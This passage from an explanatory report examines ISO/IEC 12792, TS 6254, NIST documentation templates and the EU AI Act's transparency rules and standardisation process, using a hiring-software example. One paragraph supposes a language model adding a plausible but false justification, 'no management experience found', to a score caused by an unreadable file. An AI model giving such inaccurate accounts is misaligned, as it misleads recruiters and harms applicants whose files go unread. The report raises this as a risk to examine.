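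In the hiring example, a published list of the skills that raise a score would help honest applicants describe themselves, but it would also help others stuff their CVs with the right words. A breakdown of past applicants by town, age and sex might identify the only woman over sixty who applied from a small town. Neither problem is a good reason to withhold the information from an auditor bound to confidentiality. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest different versions for different audiences, although each extra version costs money and has to be kept up to date.

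Leaving the weighing to the organisation has a weakness, because the supplier bears most of the burden of disclosure while much of the benefit goes to applicants it will never meet. Clause 5.3 does not call for the supplier to say which elements it left out or why, so readers cannot tell whether a missing element is a trade secret, an embarrassing result or not applicable. A short entry such as "withheld for privacy" would fix much of this and take little effort to write.

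### Model cards, datasheets and NIST's templates

Researchers had already designed templates for disclosure. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet is a list of questions about why someone made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents on a model's intended use, data and performance, with results broken down by group where possible.

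The model and dataset levels of 12792 cover much of the same information as the older templates. The standard adds the system around the model, the social and environmental context, and common names for the elements. Common names were needed because, as NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) found, the field had many templates and guidelines "that are not clearly aligned". The older templates do make omissions easier to notice, because a section such as "performance by group" is visibly blank if nobody fills it in. Under 12792, each organisation picks its elements from a taxonomy, so an element it leaves out does not appear as a blank.

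NIST is preparing its own templates to submit to SC 42 through the US committee that takes part in it. Its work so far shows how hard it is to agree on a minimum. In its 2025 outline, NIST advised organisations to provide every field. The July 2026 draft has seven fields in the dataset template and eight in the model template, but only one in each is required, the information that identifies the dataset or model. Two other dataset fields and one other model field are recommended. The rest, including intended use and evaluation, are optional, so a company could meet the requirement without disclosing any test results.

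NIST left out the system level because it considered documentation practices there less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact. In the hiring software, the trouble with scanned CVs comes from a file reader, a score and a recruiter's reading habits, and a document about the model alone might omit it. ISO/IEC 12792 is ahead of NIST's newer draft here because it covers the whole system.

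### A list without a minimum

The main objection to 12792 is that its common list sets no minimum for disclosure and includes no check that the disclosures are true. A supplier could advertise that it follows the standard whether it discloses forty elements or only its product's name and version, and it could fill in all of them with false values.

ISO/IEC designed the document as a base for stricter standards, which is a convincing defence of its lack of a minimum. A single minimum for every AI system would have to be low enough for a spelling checker, which would make it nearly useless for hiring software. It makes more sense for people who know recruitment to require suppliers to disclose hiring rates by sex, using the general standard's terms. NIST's draft has a mechanism for this, called a *profile*, which can make optional fields required for a given area of use but cannot relax the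 template. Until someone writes those stricter standards, though, a buyer has only the general standard's list.

A longer list of compulsory elements would do less to make documents truthful, because a dishonest supplier could enter false values for the added elements too. Amironesei and Dunietz want documents to be factual and evidence-based, but this is also a "should" in their draft, so conformity does not require it. Checking whether a document is true requires evidence from outside it, such as the supplier's records or a new test of the system. Fixed definitions help a little. If "data provenance" has an agreed meaning, a supplier whose account does not match its records can less easily claim to have misunderstood the term.

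Formal adoption has moved faster than any of this. The standards bodies of 34 European countries had until May 2026 to make 12792 a national standard, and Oman approved its own edition, OS ISO/IEC 12792:2026, on 15 June. Adoption by a standards body does not mean that companies use the standard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for people who audit AI systems, links its transparency category to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, two standards from the engineering association IEEE and other documents, but not to ISO/IEC 12792. One audit framework is weak evidence, but the omission would make sense, because an auditor needs requirements that a company can fail to meet.

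## The two standards and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, does contain requirements that a company can fail to meet. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's introduction to the law, one reason for the regulation is that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Commission counts CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the *high-risk* uses, so the hiring software and the bank's scoring system from the earlier examples are both high-risk. Under the Act, the supplier of the hiring software is the *provider*, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the retail chain is the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority.

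### Who has to inform whom

Five articles of the Act deal with information or explanation, each for a different audience.

| Article | Who informs whom | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider of a high-risk system, to authorities | Technical documentation showing that the system complies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system, to deployers | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
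| 50 | Providers and deployers, to the public | Contact with AI systems, and AI-generated or manipulated content | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model, to authorities and to companies that build on the model | Documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system, to a person affected | Explanation of an individual decision | See below |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of 29 May 2026, postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

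Article 50 took effect on its original date. Providers now have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and deployers have to disclose deepfakes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Some providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content. A chatbot on the chain's careers page therefore already has to identify itself as AI, but the software that ranks the applicants does not need Article 13 instructions for another year.

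Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The Parliament's timeline lists no separate date for this right, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules for those systems start in December 2027, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to rely on it before then.

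### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems*, a 2026 guide from VDE, the German electrical engineering association). The Act does not specify how much transparency is enough. EU product law usually leaves such details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

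The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and amended it in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft then goes to an enquiry, in which national standards bodies have twelve weeks to vote and comment. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says that seventeen partner and liaison organisations can comment too. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

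The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that only this citation creates a *presumption of conformity*, which moves the burden of proof. If the hiring supplier follows a cited transparency standard, an authority that finds the supplier's instructions inadequate has to prove that they break the law. The supplier may ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

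In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standardisation request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. These articles include the requirements for technical documentation and instructions for deployers. The request leaves out Articles 50, 53 and 86, and nobody is writing a harmonised standard under it for explaining a decision to the person affected. By October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed providers to a code of practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

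CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. Their first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in October 2026.

### How 12792 became a European standard

The Vienna Agreement allows ISO and CEN to develop standards together and lets Europe adopt international standards in full. CEN approved ISO/IEC 12792 under this agreement on 29 August 2025 and published it that November as EN ISO/IEC 12792, with no changes to the text. National bodies had to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

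ISO/IEC 12792 is a European standard but not a harmonised one. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any of the standards it had requested for the Act. In October the Parliament's researchers counted EN 18286 as the only published harmonised standard and described the rest as still in development. They did not count 12792, which was almost a year old by then. The Commission has cited neither 12792 nor TS 6254, so following either one gives a supplier no presumption of conformity.

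ISO/IEC 12792 does not look like a candidate for citation under the AI Act. A harmonised standard cited for the Act has an annex linking its clauses to the legal requirements. EN ISO/IEC 12792 has only the two annexes of the international edition. CEN could add the missing annex, but the clauses would be harder to fix. The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible. The taxonomy in 12792 consists of elements that "can be considered", wording that deliberately leaves the choice to the supplier.

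The Commission has already rejected a better-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, for this role. It found that the standard's objectives and definition of "risk" differed from those in the Act's rules on quality management, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has criticised international AI standards more broadly for protecting organisations more than individuals. In the hiring example, software that wrongly rejects one good candidate in a hundred may be a minor risk to the chain, which has plenty of other applicants, but the rejected candidate can miss out on a job. The criticism is only partly fair to 12792, which lets the organisation decide what to disclose but has elements for labour practices and consumer needs.

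### The European draft on transparency

JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for the Act's transparency rules, prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft. Its structure has changed several times. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record from the Serbian standards institute, shows that Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy and robustness as Part 2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the Serbian institute registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight in March 2026. JTC 21 has since given each topic its own part, with logging in Part 1, transparency in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3. An older document that mentions "Part 2" is therefore probably not referring to the transparency part.

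The part on logging went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the German enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The transparency part was still a draft on 3 November, when VDE recommended it as practical guidance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part's scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations that place AI systems on the market, in any sector. The description does not specify which facts a provider will have to disclose, or whether the standard will build on 12792 or TS 6254.

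iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a preview of the draft logging part, lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, as a *normative reference*. The content of such a reference becomes part of the standard's own requirements. Neither 12792 nor TS 6254 is on the list, which is unsurprising for a text about logs. If the transparency part referred to 12792 in the same way, the vocabulary of 12792 could become part of what a provider has to follow to benefit from the presumption of conformity. The European text would still have to supply the minimum that the taxonomy lacks.

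The logging draft does set minimums, based on possible harm. Providers "shall" base a system's level of traceability on the hazardous situations it could create. Where the harm would be irreversible, they must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and trace its source. If the hiring supplier concluded that discrimination could do irreversible harm and that applicants typically took a year to discover it, logs kept for only a month would fail the standard. A transparency rule built this way could require more detailed disclosures for hiring software than for a spelling checker.

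The logging draft reached enquiry more than fifteen months after its due date, and iTeh expects publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave the Commission and the companies only about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### Article 13 and the taxonomy compared

Until the transparency part is finished, a provider could use 12792 to organise its Article 13 instructions. The left column of the table follows VDE's summary of Article 13(3). The author made the matches based on the standard's headings, and they have no official status.

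| Article 13(3) item | Closest elements of 12792 | What the provider must still take from the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Basic information | The authorised representative, if there is one |
| Characteristics, capabilities and limitations | Intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, quality and performance | Which risks and performance figures to include |
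| Predetermined changes | Configuration management, models in evolutive systems | Which changes count as predetermined |
| Human oversight measures | Human factors | The measures that Article 14 requires |
| Operational requirements, hardware and maintenance | Deployment methods, compute hardware | Maintenance of the system, which has no heading of its own |
| Logging mechanisms | Logging and storing | The logging that Article 12 requires |

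Every item on the Act's list has at least a rough counterpart in the taxonomy, so the taxonomy is a reasonable checklist, but filling it in does not make the disclosure good enough. The hiring supplier could complete the entry for functional limitations by writing "some file formats may reduce accuracy". Article 13 requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and this sentence omits the fact that scanned applications score 0. The supplier also could not leave that fact out by weighing costs and benefits, as clause 5.3 of the standard permits, because limitations are on the Act's list.

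The Act also requires, where appropriate, information about the system's performance on particular groups of people. The auditor in the hiring example still had to request this after reading everything else. 12792 also covers topics well beyond Article 13, including carbon footprint and labour practices. Disclosing these may please a supplier's customers, but it does not help the supplier comply with Article 13.

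A shared vocabulary would help here, but not everyone who advises companies on the Act uses the same definitions. VDE's guide of November 2026 takes its definitions of transparency and explainability from an ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI, which defines transparency as the level of access to "the algorithm and data used". That definition is much narrower than the one in ISO/IEC 12792.

### What TS 6254 can do for deployers and applicants

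Transparency in the Act includes what ISO/IEC calls explainability, because deployers need to understand the reasons for an output to interpret it. The list in Article 13 includes, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. TS 6254 can help the supplier work out that a recruiter needs a short, local explanation of one score and choose a method that produces it, but it cannot establish that the explanation is sufficient under Article 13.

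The specification allows justifications, which creates a risk here. Suppose the software gives a scanned application a score of 0 because it cannot read the file, and a language model adds the explanation "no management experience found". The explanation is plausible, and a recruiter who believes it will put the application aside instead of opening the file, as they would if they knew the rationale.

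Article 86 requires information that no explanation method can extract from a model. Suppose the applicant who scored 41 ranked 260th and the recruiters stopped reading after the first 200 applications. A method from TS 6254 might show that gaps in her employment lowered her score. Only the chain can tell her that the score decided the reading order and that nobody opened her application, which is probably the most important fact about the decision. But the chain depends on the supplier to explain the 41, and cannot explain it if the supplier provides only the scores.

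The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may give her a further claim. According to VDE, when the GDPR covers an automated decision, people may be entitled to understandable information on how the decision used their personal data. That information amounts to a rationale, which the bank's letter about debt did not give.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies sell most of their texts, including those that support laws. The German edition of 12792 costs at least 155.30 euros, and DIN charges at least 105.20 euros even for the draft on human oversight that it published for comment. These prices will hardly matter to a large supplier, but they might to a rejected applicant or a small charity.

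In a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

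The distinction is legally clear, but under it the public gets access only after the drafters have made their choices. Nobody has a right to read 12792 free of charge, because the Commission has not cited it. If the European transparency standard made 12792 a normative reference and the Commission then cited that standard, readers would need both texts to know what to do, and it would be hard to defend publishing one free of charge while selling the other.

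### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominate the drafting and want light standards that would leave the Act with little force. According to the group's figures, reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), 54 of the 143 members of JTC 21 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%.

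The Commission replied that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. How consultants are counted might explain some of the disagreement. Without the 24 consultants, the companies' share in the campaign group's count falls from 55% to 38%. But a consultant may be working for a company, and outsiders cannot check, because the committee's platform identifies only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics.

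Headcounts also don't measure differences in time and money. The EU funds some participation by groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of 366,000 euros a year for all its standards work, including AI. These groups have some influence in JTC 21, where the confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness and the small-business group convenes the working group on risk and quality management.

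In autumn 2025 the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board caused a further dispute by handing the most delayed AI standards to small groups of selected experts to finish. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the projects asked for a return to the usual consensus process. CEN and CENELEC answered that the departure was "exceptional", according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*. Smaller groups can work faster, but it becomes more important to know who the experts are.

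Corporate Europe Observatory had taken its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants.

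In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their standards and was working to involve civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

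The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on suggestions, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations. But the Commission does write the standardisation requests, and the current one already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. A future request, perhaps the one not yet issued for general-purpose models, could ask them to publish who each expert works for.
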